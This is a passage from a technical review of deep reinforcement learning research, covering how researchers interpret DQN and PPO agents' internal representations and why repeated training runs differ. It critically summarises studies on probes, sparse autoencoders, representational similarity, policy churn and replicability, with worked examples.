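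The maps are more convincing as a way to find faults. The Seaquest agent scored about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for human experts. Its hidden layer separated states with a rescued diver on board from states without one, yet its Q-values were no higher with a diver. In Pac-Man, states with a visible bonus box formed their own cluster and had lower Q-values, although the box is worth 100 points, which reward clipping had reduced to 1. Q-values were also wrong at the start of a game, when blank frames pad the four-frame stack.

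To rely less on judgement by eye, Zahavy and colleagues also had a program group the states by their map coordinates and estimated value. It largely reproduced the manual clusters in Breakout. None of 10,000 random groupings scored better on any of their four criteria, but random groupings are easy to beat because they ignore the similarity between successive frames.

### A network built to be easier to interpret

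Annasamy and Sycara (2018), in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, redesigned the end of the network. For each action, their agent has 20 keys. A key $k_i^a$ is a learned list of 256 numbers, as long as the representation $h(s)$ in this network, and it comes with a fixed value $v_i$ between −25 and 25. The network compares the representation with every key for an action and averages the values, giving more weight to the keys that match best:

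$$w_i^a(s) = \frac{e^{h(s)\cdot k_i^a}}{\sum_j e^{h(s)\cdot k_j^a}}, \qquad Q(s,a) = \sum_i w_i^a(s)\, v_i.$$

If a key with value 20 gets a weight of 0.9 and a key with value −10 gets the remaining 0.1, the Q-value is 17. A key works like the centre of a cluster of states in which the action has roughly the same value.

The agent also learned to redraw the screen from its representation, so Annasamy and Sycara could feed in a key and see the kind of screen it stands for. In Ms. Pac-Man, the pictures for keys with a value of 25 showed yellow blobs in various places that differed between actions. This suggested that the network had memorised positions of Pac-Man and linked each one to a move.

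Annasamy and Sycara tested the pictures by choosing actions based on a comparison of the current screen with the redrawn keys. These choices matched the agent's own 31 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent for a random choice among nine actions. A fairer baseline is to always choose the agent's most common action, which would match more than a fifth of the time because three actions made up nearly 65 per cent of its moves. The pictures therefore explain only a small part of what the agent did. Annasamy and Sycara say that agreement of 80 to 90 per cent would have been needed to show that the network memorises arrangements of objects.

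Annasamy and Sycara's tests of behaviour are stronger evidence. They ran the experiments described in the previous section, with the extra pellet in Ms. Pac-Man and the upside-down formation in Space Invaders. When the agent went past the pellet, its weights stayed concentrated on a few keys, which suggests that the pellet barely changed the representation. Annasamy and Sycara conclude that the features are shallow and that the agent does not model how objects interact.

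This conclusion fits the agents they tested but may not fit Q-networks in general. The reported scores are averages over three seeds, whereas the two tests describe a fully trained agent. They trained their agents for 10 million game frames, about two days of play, compared with 38 days for Mnih and colleagues. The redesign may also have contributed to the result, because the redrawing task trains the hidden layer to record where things are on the screen. When they gave that task more weight, the pictures improved and the score fell by about 45 per cent.

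### Features and probes

A single hidden unit can be hard to interpret because it may respond to several unrelated things. According to the theory of superposition, a network can store more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate these features. It expands a layer's activity into a much longer list, in which only a few entries may be active at once, and then reconstructs the original activity from that list. Researchers hope that each entry will correspond to one recognisable feature.

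*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, a student research project by DuPlessie, applied a sparse autoencoder to a small DQN agent for Ms. Pac-Man. The autoencoder expanded the last hidden layer from 512 numbers to 2,048 and kept the 50 most active. The Q-values are weighted sums of the hidden layer, so a feature with strength $f$ that adds a pattern $d$ to that layer changes the Q-value of action $a$ by $f\,(w_a \cdot d)$, where $w_a$ is the vector of weights for that action.

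Feature 55 was active in about 1 per cent of frames, when the player was moving left along the bottom of the maze. It favoured continuing or turning up over turning back, which makes sense in the game. Feature 1410 was active while the player was losing the last life. The game ignores the joystick at that moment, so DuPlessie argues that learning this feature brought the network no benefit. The feature couldn't improve the score, but it could well reduce the training loss. No reward comes after the last life, so the correct Q-values are zero, and a network that detects the moment can predict them better. Training can therefore lead a value-based agent to represent things that predict reward even when they don't affect any decision.

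The autoencoder worked only moderately well. About 80 per cent of its features never became active in 1,000 games. That leaves roughly 410, fewer than the 512 units they came from, although the method is designed to find more features than units. Because 50 features are active at a time, the average working feature is active in about 12 per cent of frames, and DuPlessie considers features above 10 per cent unlikely to be interpretable. The paper discusses two features of one agent and doesn't report switching either off during play.

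To use a probe, a researcher chooses a quantity in advance and trains a small model, the probe, to read it from a hidden layer. Dumas, Laurito and colleagues used probes to look for the state value in PPO agents that played Pong against each other. They mostly studied one agent, which had separate networks for its policy and its value estimate. When they trained probes with the value network's outputs as labels, the probes could also read the value from the policy network.

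They then tried to find it without labels, using the symmetry of a two-player game. A position worth 0.3 to one player is worth −0.3 to the other. If $s$ and $s'$ are the same moment seen from the two sides, the probe's output $f$ should satisfy $f(s) = -f(s')$. They trained it to minimise

$$L = \big(f(s)+f(s')\big)^2 + \alpha\Big[\big(1-|f(s)|\big)^2 + \big(1-|f(s')|\big)^2\Big],$$

where the second part stops the probe from outputting zero everywhere. This found the value in late layers of the value network. In the policy network, it found which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching.

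The formula shows how that can happen. A probe that outputs 1 when the ball is on the opponent's side and −1 when it is on the player's own side has a loss of zero, while an accurate value probe that outputs 0.3 and −0.3 has a loss of $0.98\alpha$. The unsupervised result is therefore weak evidence that the policy network lacks a state value. The supervised result is also weak evidence that it has one, because a probe can use the ball's position to help predict who will win the point. Even if the network does represent the value, the policy may not depend on it. Dumas and colleagues call their work an initial exploration and give no measure of the probes' accuracy.

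Each of these studies describes the activity of a layer, but none traces how the network computes it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reserves the term "circuit" for an account of how components interact across layers to produce behaviour. For DuPlessie's agent, a circuit would run from the pixels that show the player at the bottom of the maze, through particular filters, to feature 55 and the Q-value of "up". A researcher could test each link by switching it off.

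### Comparing representations

None of this shows whether the algorithm makes a difference. Researchers can't compare two agents unit by unit, because the seventh unit of one network has nothing to do with the seventh unit of another. Representational similarity analysis, which comes from neuroscience, avoids this by comparing pairs of states within each network. For every pair, it computes the cosine similarity of their activity after subtracting the average activity $\bar h$ over all states:

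$$S_{ij} = \frac{(h_i - \bar h)\cdot(h_j - \bar h)}{\|h_i - \bar h\|\;\|h_j - \bar h\|}.$$

The result is 1 if the two patterns point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. For example, if three states have centred activity of (3, 1), (6, 2) and (−1, 3) in a layer of two units, the similarity is 1 between the first and second states and 0 between the first and third. The table of similarities has one row and one column per state, so its size doesn't depend on the network.

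Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, used this to ask which states DQN and PPO represent alike. They considered two ways in which states can match. The simpler one is that the same action is best in both. The other uses a homomorphism of the Markov decision process (MDP), the formal name for an environment with states, actions, transitions and rewards. A homomorphism maps the environment onto a smaller one that works the same way. In this study it comes from a symmetry $g$, which relabels states and actions without changing what happens:

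$$P(s' \mid s,a) = P(gs' \mid gs, ga), \qquad r(s,a) = r(gs, ga).$$

Their example is a grid of two by two cells with the goal at the top right. Reflecting the grid along the diagonal through the goal swaps the bottom right cell with the top left one. It also swaps "up" with "right" and "down" with "left". With a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, where the episode ends, and $\gamma = 0.9$, the correct Q-values are:

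| Cell | Up | Right | Down | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Top left | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 |

The bottom right and top left cells have the same four numbers in a different order. They are equivalent, so an agent that used the reflection could treat them as one state and halve the number of Q-values it has to learn. An older criterion, bisimulation, would keep them separate because it requires the same action to have the same effect in both. Grouping by best action instead puts the bottom right cell with the bottom left one, since "up" is a best action in both.

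No Q-network can represent the two equivalent cells identically in its last hidden layer. If it did, it would assign them the same Q-values, and the agent would choose the same action in both and walk into a wall in one. The layer's activity in the two cells can still be very similar, because the Q-values differ little relative to their overall size.

### DQN and PPO in a labyrinth

For the main experiment, Halvagal and colleagues trained one network with DQN and another with PPO on a version of a maze that neuroscientists had built for mice. The agent sees the maze from above, as an image, and makes six left-or-right decisions to reach a goal. Both networks had two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers, with only their outputs differing, and both learned to solve the maze.

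After training, the DQN network represented equivalent states similarly and states with the same best action differently. The PPO network showed the reverse. Halvagal and colleagues compared these results with the average over all pairs of states and with the same networks before training, which deals with the objection that an untrained network might show the same pattern.

The two ways of matching states overlap, so one could in principle produce the other. Of all pairs of states, 2.4 per cent are equivalent and 30 per cent share a best action. Among the equivalent pairs, 62 per cent also share a best action, but only 5 per cent of the pairs that share a best action are equivalent.

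Grouping by equivalence can't explain PPO's result. If a layer gave equivalent pairs a similarity of 1 and all other pairs 0, the pairs that share a best action would average only 0.05. The best action also can't be the only thing that organises the PPO network's hidden layers. If a layer gave pairs with the same best action a similarity of 1 and all other pairs 0, equivalent pairs would average 0.62, twice the 0.30 for all pairs, but in the PPO network they stayed near the overall average.

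DQN's result is less certain than the figures suggest, because the network may have grouped states by how much reward lay ahead without representing the maze's symmetry. DQN learns to estimate values, and equivalent states always have the same state value. Halvagal and colleagues acknowledge that in this maze the structure of the value function coincides with the homomorphism. A researcher could separate the two explanations by comparing equivalent states with states that have equal values but lie in differently shaped parts of the maze.

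The difference between the algorithms holds either way, which makes sense because DQN trains its network to predict how much reward will follow, whereas a PPO policy only has to output the right action. The PPO network also had to estimate the state value from the same hidden layers, but its estimates were less accurate than DQN's, which suggests that the policy influenced those layers more than the value estimate did.

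### Objective or data collection?

DQN and PPO also get their training data from different sources, so the difference between them might not come from their objectives. Halvagal and colleagues therefore added Deep SARSA, which learns values like DQN but is on-policy like PPO. They trained it on a smaller maze with four decisions and retrained DQN and PPO on the same maze.

| | Learns values | Learns the policy directly |
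|---|---|---|
| Data from older policies | DQN: equivalent states similar | Not tested |
| Data from the current policy | Deep SARSA: equivalent states similar | PPO: states with the same best action similar |

Deep SARSA, a well-chosen control, gave the same result as DQN, which makes the learning objective the more likely cause. However, to help it learn, SARSA was given extra rewards for getting closer to the goal, measured by shortest path length. Equivalent states are equally far from the goal, so these rewards may have encouraged the similarity the experiment was meant to detect. Repeating the comparison with the same extra rewards for every agent, or with none, would show whether they did. In the smaller maze, DQN and SARSA also showed moderately raised similarity between states with the same best action, so the contrast with PPO was less clear than in the larger maze.

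### Cartpole, Pong and transfer between games

Cartpole and Pong don't have an exact reduction that is easy to compute, so Halvagal and colleagues used mirror images instead. They flipped states left to right in Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and top to bottom in Pong. Since they didn't know the best actions, they grouped states by the action the trained agent chose.

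In Cartpole, only DQN represented mirrored states as more similar than random pairs. Both DQN and PPO represented states with the same action as similar and states with opposite actions as dissimilar, so only the difference on mirrored states carried over from the labyrinth. DQN's result is notable because mirrored states normally call for opposite pushes.

In Pong, DQN's representations of mirrored states were only slightly more similar than the baseline. PPO's representations of states with the same action were more similar, but only in its later layers, and most clearly in the part that outputs the policy. That part has to separate actions in any agent that plays well, so this result is weak evidence about how PPO represents the game. Halvagal and colleagues suggest that convolutional filters, which cover small areas, may make it hard for a network to represent a symmetry of the whole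 screen.

They also asked whether the representations matter for later learning. They trained agents on Breakout, Space Invaders or Pong for 10 million steps, gave them a new output layer and trained them on one of the other games. Average final scores were higher than with training from scratch in five of DQN's six transfers and one of PPO's six. Most of DQN's gains were smaller than the standard deviation of the from-scratch scores. Its clearest gain was from 4.15 to 5.45 in Breakout after Space Invaders. The largest change was a drop from 11.78 to 5.89 in Pong after Space Invaders.

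Halvagal and colleagues explain the loss by the direction of the mirror symmetry, which is left to right in Space Invaders and top to bottom in Pong. This is plausible, but Breakout also has left-to-right symmetry, and training on it slightly raised DQN's Pong score. QR-DQN gave mixed results, and one of its six rows in the results table is inconsistent, because the scores fall from 21.65 to 4.15 but the reported change is a gain of 0.84. Halvagal and colleagues describe the link between representation and transfer as a correlation, and suggest testing it properly by training PPO to represent equivalent states alike.

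How far these results apply beyond the agents examined depends on how many the team trained, and the numbers are small:

| Experiment | Agents behind the result |
|---|---|
| Labyrinth | One DQN and one PPO network |
| Smaller labyrinth with Deep SARSA | Number not given |
| Cartpole | Number not given |
| Pong | Pretrained DQN and PPO models from a public collection |
| Transfer after 10 million steps | Three seeds |
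| Transfer after 200 million steps | One seed |

The strength of the labyrinth contrast is therefore known only for two networks, but its direction has better support. DQN represented equivalent or mirrored states as more similar than the baseline in both labyrinths, in Cartpole and in Pong, with a separately trained agent for each. Chance differences between training runs would be unlikely to produce that result every time. There is similar evidence that PPO groups states by action, except that DQN also did so in Cartpole.

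The researchers applied the same analysis to a large language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which they asked to navigate a small maze described in text. States with the same best action had similar representations in every prompt format, but equivalent states stood out clearly only when the prompt drew the maze as a tree. The weights were the same each time, so the way a task is presented can change which similarities appear.

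### Comparisons across more agents and designs

By contrast, Pandev (2025) concludes in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* that value-based agents such as DQN have unstructured internal representations. He compared DQN with PPO and three agents that receive extra reward for exploring, all in the platform game CoinRun. On a measure of how clearly states fall into clusters, DQN scored lowest at 0.28, PPO scored 0.34, and the best of the three exploring agents scored 0.46.

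The experiment can't support this, because Pandev measured the clusters in a separate network, trained to compress the screens each agent had collected, and not in the agents' own hidden layers. The scores therefore reflect which screens the agents visited. The DQN agent earned little reward throughout its million steps of training, so it may have seen less of the game. The study covers one environment and doesn't report how many times each agent was trained.

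*An Atari Model Zoo* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) provides a better basis for comparing algorithms. It covers seven algorithms on 55 Atari games, with at least three training runs each. Three of the algorithms are value-based: DQN, Rainbow and Ape-X, a DQN variant with dueling streams. Two are policy-gradient methods. The other two are evolutionary methods, which change the weights at random and keep the changes that work. All the networks share DQN's convolutional design.

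Averaged over three runs per algorithm and a sample of games, the first-layer filters of DQN, Rainbow, Ape-X and the policy-gradient method A2C gave more weight to the current frame than to the three earlier ones. The evolutionary agents showed no such preference. The preference therefore distinguishes methods that use gradients from those that don't, but not value-based agents from policy-gradient ones. Performance matters too, since the filters of DQN and A2C looked more random in the game Venture, where both often fail to learn.

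Such and colleagues also examined individual networks. In an Ape-X agent that played Seaquest, they found a unit in the third convolutional layer that responded to submarines, which they confirmed by collecting the parts of the screen that activated it most. They also generated images that would strongly activate an output unit in one representative run each of DQN and Rainbow. Rainbow's image showed a recognisable submarine and seabed, while DQN's did not. The difference might come from the output format, because Rainbow's output unit represents the probability of a particular return and DQN's represents an average return. With one run of each, it might also come from the seed.

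When Such and colleagues added noise to the screen, agents that learn a policy directly lost a smaller share of their score than value-based agents. But the value-based agents had higher scores to begin with, which also makes the algorithms hard to compare. The researchers therefore plan to repeat the test with agents of equal ability, which the saved checkpoints make possible for some of the algorithms.

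The largest study keeps the objective mostly fixed and varies the rest. In *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022) trained DQN agents to reach a goal in a maze. They then froze the hidden layers up to the representation and trained new layers on top to reach a different goal. They counted the representation as having transferred if the new agent learned faster than one trained from scratch. The study's more than 25,000 settings come from testing 150 representations on 173 goals, so the number of separately trained representations is far smaller.

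Some of the agents also had to make an extra prediction, such as the next state, as an auxiliary task. The team compared two activation functions, the rules that turn a unit's input into its output. The usual one, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero. The other, fuzzy tiling activation, spreads each number over several units, only a few of which are active at a time. With ReLU and no auxiliary task, learning with the frozen representation was slower than learning from scratch. With fuzzy tiling, representations transferred consistently, with or without an auxiliary task. ReLU was better only when the new goal was very similar to the old one.

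Wang and colleagues also measured six properties of each representation, including its sparsity (how few units are active at once) and how much it simplifies the values that the later layers compute. The representations that transferred best simplified the values a great deal but were only moderately sparse. A Rainbow agent that transferred between versions of the same Atari game also simplified the values a great deal, but its representation was sparser than those in the maze.

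Changing the activation function affected the maze agents' transfer more than any auxiliary task did, although they all learned Q-values in the same way. Halvagal and colleagues used the same hidden-layer design for DQN and PPO in the labyrinth, which was the right way to isolate the effect of the objective. But both networks used ReLU, and a DQN agent with a different activation function might group its states differently.

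## Why do repeated training runs differ, and by how much?

A second training run gives a different agent even when the researcher keeps the algorithm, the network and every setting the same. In DQN, chance enters at five points:

- Before training, the program fills the network with random weights. Every later update starts from them.
- During play, the agent takes exploratory actions. At first it acts entirely at random, so chance alone decides what it sees.
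- At each update, two agents with identical replay buffers can draw different transitions and so take different gradient steps.
- The environment may be random. Many Atari experiments now use "sticky actions", where the game repeats the previous action a quarter of the time instead of carrying out the new one.
- The graphics processor (GPU) may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding makes the order matter. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 gives 1,000 from left to right, because rounding removes each 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,010.

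In a simulated environment, a seed can fix the first four because they all come from random number generators. The seed doesn't control GPU arithmetic, so two runs with the same seed can still produce different agents. *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) notes that many researchers don't control such sources of variation, or don't report how they did.

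### Varying one source at a time

Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how each source of variation affects DQN. They gave every source its own seed and switched the GPU to a mode that repeats its calculations exactly. Five runs with the same seeds then produced identical networks. They then let one source vary at a time and trained five networks for each on Breakout, for 20 million steps. Every network played 100 games with a greedy policy under varied conditions.

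| Source left to vary | Mean final score | Standard deviation across networks | As a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 146.7 | 0 | 0% |
| Replay sampling | 132.8 | 8.9 | 7% |
| GPU arithmetic | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12% |
| Exploratory actions | 126.9 | 21.4 | 17% |
| Sticky actions | 29.0 | 10.9 | 38% |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 47.4 | 44% |

The GPU result is the most surprising. These five networks had the same initial weights and seeds, and identical experiences for tens of thousands of steps. Then the rounding differences grew large enough to change an action, and by the end the scores differed by about as much as in the runs with different exploratory actions.

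The order of the rows is much less certain. With only five networks per row, Nagarajan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the effects of initial weights and exploration. The sticky-action agents also trained and played in a different version of the game, so their percentage isn't directly comparable with the others. When the team scored each network at its best checkpoint rather than its last, the figure for replay sampling rose from 7 to 21 per cent, mainly because one network had briefly scored over 200. Each row also keeps the other sources at a single setting, so the exploration row, for example, shows only the effect of exploration on networks that start from one particular set of weights.

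### How a small difference grows

A reinforcement learning agent produces its own training data, so a difference in Q-values between two runs can change the agent's actions and therefore the data for its next updates. Two image classifiers with different initial weights, by contrast, still train on the same pictures.

The same training procedure can produce two kinds of agent, depending on what they find early in training. Suppose an agent can collect a small reward nearby, or a large one at the end of a path with six turns, each with two options. While it acts entirely at random, it gets all six turns right once in 64 attempts on average. If this phase lasts 50 attempts, about 45 per cent of agents never find the large reward during it, and they learn to prefer the small one. If the greedy action is then wrong at every turn and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, such an agent takes the other option one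 time in 20, so it completes the path on average once in $20^6$, or 64 million, attempts. The agents that found the large reward keep returning to it and learn more about that part of the environment.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this growth the cascading effect. In their experiment, the scores within each group were close together early in training and spread apart later. Sharing a seed also does less to keep two agents similar once they have separated, because they then take the same exploratory action in different places.

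Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) measured the contrast with supervised learning in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. For each task, they took the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of performance across runs and divided it by the range of possible performance. In their supervised experiments, which included 100 runs each of two image classifiers, this spread never exceeded 5 per cent. When they trained PPO 100 times to swing up a pendulum, about 30 per cent of the runs failed, with returns near zero. The failed runs resemble the agents in the example that never find the large reward, though the cause may differ.

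In *Unpacking Performance Variability in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers examined which states the agents visit. They trained five PPO agents on each of eight Atari games, with only the seed differing, and recorded 30 games by each trained agent. For each game they sorted 5,000 screens per agent into 100 clusters of similar screens. If agent $i$ has a share $p_i(c)$ of its screens in cluster $c$, the distance between two agents is

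$$\mathrm{TV}(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c |p_i(c) - p_j(c)|.$$

This is 0 if both agents divide their time between the clusters in the same way, and 1 if they share no clusters.

In Freeway, the five agents scored between 21.27 and 22.03, and most distances were below 0.1. In KungFuMaster, the scores ranged from 3,600 to 37,453. The four better agents visited similar states, with distances of at most 0.22 with 50 clusters, while the weakest agent was at least 0.69 from each of them. In Boxing, many pairs of agents shared almost no clusters.

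The researchers also fed one agent's screens to another agent's networks. In Freeway, the two agents' policies were nearly the same. In Boxing, the KL divergence between two policies was often above 5. At a divergence of 5, the first agent's actions are typically about 150 times as probable under its own policy as under the other's. When all five agents started from identical weights, their Qbert scores still ranged from 800 to 4,050, so chance events during training were enough to make the agents differ.

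These results fit the feedback loop but don't establish it. The researchers recorded the screens after training, and agents with different policies will see different screens whatever made the policies differ. Pong also fits the pattern poorly. The researchers describe its scores as highly consistent, yet with 50 clusters one agent's distance from each of the other four was between 0.57 and 0.77. They note that measuring the states during training would show whether the difference in experience comes first.

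It is also unclear how far the PPO results apply to value-based agents. PPO learns from fresh data, whereas DQN also reuses old experiences stored in a replay buffer. The researchers suggest that this buffer could reduce divergence by averaging over many experiences, or increase it if lucky early episodes are overrepresented. For DQN, the Breakout experiment is more direct evidence of the loop, because the GPU runs initially differed only in rounding.

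### Policy churn

The greedy policy also keeps changing within a single run. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, compared Q-networks before and after one update, on states from the replay buffer. For greedy policies, their measure is the fraction of states where the greedy action changes:

$$\overline{W} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s} \mathbb{1}\Big[\arg\max_a Q(s,a;\theta_{\text{before}}) \neq \arg\max_a Q(s,a;\theta_{\text{after}})\Big],$$

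where $N$ is the number of states. Across 15 Atari games with three runs each, the average was about 9 per cent for Double DQN. It was about 6 per cent for R2D2, a value-based agent with a recurrent network, meaning one that carries information from earlier frames forward.

Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes to change the greedy action in 10 per cent of states. The median guess was 1,000, but the actual number is about one. At that rate, an agent that performs ten million updates changes its greedy action about a million times in an average state.

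An update on 32 transitions can affect so many states because they all share the same hidden layers. Adjusting a filter to correct the Q-values for one screen also shifts them for thousands of others. The Q-values of different actions are often very close, as in the Seaquest example, so a small shift can reverse the order of the actions.

Schaul and colleagues tested several explanations for churn. It stayed high when they continued training on data from a fixed policy, and when they replaced the agent's own estimates in the targets with observed returns. It dropped sharply when they froze part of the network so that learning became linear. A method that widens the gaps between action values also reduced it substantially. They conclude that the likely cause is noisy updates combined with a deep network in which each update can affect every state.

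Churn contributes to the feedback loop because each change of greedy action also changes what the agent does next. In many games, Double DQN learned well even when random actions stopped after the first 2 per cent of training. But when the agent also acted with its target network, which stays fixed for 120,000 frames at a time, performance collapsed in most games, apparently because churn had been providing much of the exploration. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how unintended changes in value estimates and in the policy feed into each other as training continues.

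In Pong, the greedy action still changed in about 5 per cent of states per update after the score had stopped improving. Many of these changes must be harmless, for instance because the ball is far away and several moves work equally well. They still matter to someone explaining why the agent goes left on a particular screen, because after the next update it may go right there and get the same score.

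The choice of checkpoint can affect scores too. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), researchers trained two DQN variants with 50 seeds each on two tasks and evaluated 501 checkpoints per run. Over the last 20 checkpoints, the standard deviation of a typical run's return was between 5.1 and 21.0 points, depending on the variant and the task. The same figure was at most 0.6 for the paper's own method, which stores its values in a table. The DQN runs also differed more from one another when each was scored by its final checkpoint alone, without smoothing. Some of the apparent variation between runs therefore comes from when the network was saved.

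Repeating an analysis on several neighbouring checkpoints takes little compute and helps show whether the result depends on one moment in training, but it doesn't replace a second run.

### Differences between agents and differences between games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran TRPO, a policy-gradient method that preceded PPO, ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. Only the seed differed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves were far apart, and a t-test gave $t = -9.09$ and $p = 0.0016$. If the curves had been labelled as two different algorithms, most readers would have concluded that one was better.

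Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some divisions will show a larger difference between the groups than others. The experiment shows that averages of five runs can mislead, but not how often they do. Henderson and colleagues also found large differences between three published implementations of TRPO, which had average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah with the same network size. A team that repeats an experiment with different code may therefore be using a different training procedure, even if the algorithm has the same name.

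One trained agent's score can also vary from game to game. If $G$ is the score in one game, the total variance has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(G \mid \text{agent})\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[G \mid \text{agent}]\big).$$

The first part is variation between games played by the same agent, and the second is variation between agents. Suppose half of all games end with a score of 0 and half with 100, so the total variance is 2,500. If every agent scores 0 in half its games and 100 in the rest, all of that variance is between games. If instead half the agents always score 0 and the others always score 100, it is all between agents, and only then could another training run produce an agent with a different average score.

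In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) separated differences between agents from variation in a single agent's scores. They trained ten agents with each of three policy-gradient methods on five Atari games, and had every agent play 100 games. In Qbert, the scores of individual A2C agents clustered in two ranges, and the overall mean of 2,425 fell between them, where scores were among the rarest. In one set of Space Invaders agents, two clusters appeared only when the researchers pooled all ten agents, so they came from differences between agents. In Breakout, the scores covered nearly the whole range possible on the first level.

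Clary and colleagues left out DQN because it took too long to train, and its variance is probably divided differently between training runs and repeated games by one agent. Policy-gradient agents choose actions at random according to learned probabilities, so they can play differently each time. A greedy DQN agent in a deterministic game repeats the same moves from the same starting position, which is why Nagarajan and colleagues gave theirs 100 different starting positions.

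More recent measurements cover value-based agents. Tanaka and Mahmood compared DQN with Rainbow on five Atari games and found that the two varied similarly between runs, with large variation in some games. Rainbow's six changes to DQN improve its scores, but they don't seem to make training more repeatable. Tanaka and Mahmood average performance over the whole run, so their result describes the course of training more than the finished agents. An agent that learns late scores poorly on this measure even if it ends up playing well.

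### What it means to repeat a result

Researchers use "replicable" in several senses. Nagarajan and colleagues use it to mean that repeating an experiment exactly gives the same numbers. This requires the same hardware and software as well as the same seeds. Their deterministic program produced different learning curves on two machines with different GPUs, operating systems and library versions.

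The formal theory asks for something harder. Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, divide the randomness into two parts. The algorithm's internal randomness $r$, such as its initial weights, is the same in both runs. The data from the environment, $S_1$ and $S_2$, are drawn afresh. An algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ is $\rho$-replicable if

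$$\Pr\big[\mathcal{A}(S_1; r) \neq \mathcal{A}(S_2; r)\big] \leq \rho.$$

In reinforcement learning, the output is the final policy. With $\rho = 0.05$, two runs must therefore produce identical policies, not just similar scores, at least 95 per cent of the time, even though the environment responded differently.

The main technique is to round estimates to a grid whose position is random but shared between the runs. Suppose two runs estimate the same quantity as 0.49 and 0.51, and the grid cells are 0.2 wide. The estimates round to different values only if a boundary falls between them, which has a probability of $0.02/0.2$, or 10 per cent. Wider cells make agreement more likely but make the rounded estimates less accurate.

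Eaton and colleagues prove that this works with exploration when rewards and transitions are linear in known features, but their guarantee requires an enormous amount of data. Doubling the length of an episode multiplies the required number of episodes by $2^{62}$, more than four billion billion. Their methods needed far less data in practice. On Cartpole, a version of Q-learning with rounding became replicable using a fraction of a standard dataset. The guarantees don't cover DQN, because its network has to learn its own features.

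The researchers also tried rounding in deep networks. They trained PQN, the algorithm without a replay buffer or target network, 15 times per version on Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout, and rounded its Q-values to a fixed grid. With rounding, the runs chose the same action more often on recorded expert play. On Breakout, rounding alone lowered the score, but adding regularisation, which penalises large weights, brought it back to about the usual level.

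Some of this agreement may come from ties. Suppose one network gives "left" a value of 15.04 and "right" 15.00, and another gives "left" 15.01 and "right" 15.03. Rounded to one decimal place, all four values are 15.0. If ties go to the first action on the list, and that action is "left", both agents go left even though the networks' unrounded values rank the actions differently.

Other researchers have relaxed the requirement of identical policies to list replicability, which requires only that the policy almost always comes from a short list. In a small test in *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), greedy planning produced 168 different policies in 500 runs, because many actions had nearly equal values. A planner that allowed for small differences in value produced as few as 12.

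In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) aim instead for similar action probabilities across runs in the states that trained agents visit. Their method makes an agent's choices more random wherever two separately initialised value networks disagree. If two runs give Q-values of (1.0, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.0) for the same two actions, their greedy actions differ. With a softmax at temperature 1, each run chooses its preferred action only about 52 per cent of the time, so the two policies are nearly the same. On 18 simulated control tasks, the method reduced divergence between runs by up to a factor of 100 and roughly halved the variance in returns. These agents choose continuous movements, so the result doesn't carry over directly to DQN.

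The two value networks in a run train on the same data, but early in training their disagreement correlated with the disagreement between separate runs. Comparing the two networks may therefore help a researcher find states where another run would act differently.

Fixing the seed lets a second team recreate an agent and check an explanation of it, provided that the hardware and software also match. To find out whether the explanation holds for other agents, a researcher has to change the seed. The five deterministic Breakout runs all produced the same agent. It scored 146.7, above the average of every group in which something varied, so it may not have been a typical DQN agent. Formal replicability doesn't show what happens under other seeds either, because its definition compares two runs that share their internal randomness. An algorithm that ignored its data and used the seed to pick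 a policy would satisfy the definition perfectly, yet each new seed could give a different policy.

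## Do equally good agents behave alike and share an explanation?

Suppose ten training runs produce ten DQN agents with about the same score in Space Invaders. A researcher studies one agent and concludes that it moves left on a certain screen to hide under a shelter. The other nine may do something else on that screen, or move left in response to something other than the shelter, and she can't tell which from their scores. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return equally good agents with different strategies. These strategies earn about the same reward, so the seed determines which one an agent learns.

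Agreement in behaviour and agreement in explanation need separate tests, because agents that act identically can still depend on different inputs.

### Measuring agreement between agents

Avery and colleagues measure agreement in behaviour with a score they call interventional robustness, or R. They compute it in five steps:

1. Train eleven agents with the same training procedure, changing only the seed.
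2. Let one of them play, and pick 30 states at random from its game.
3. Make copies of each state with one thing altered, such as a missing shelter.
4. Record the action that each of the other ten agents takes in every state, altered or not.
5. Turn the spread of actions in each state into a number between 0 and 1.

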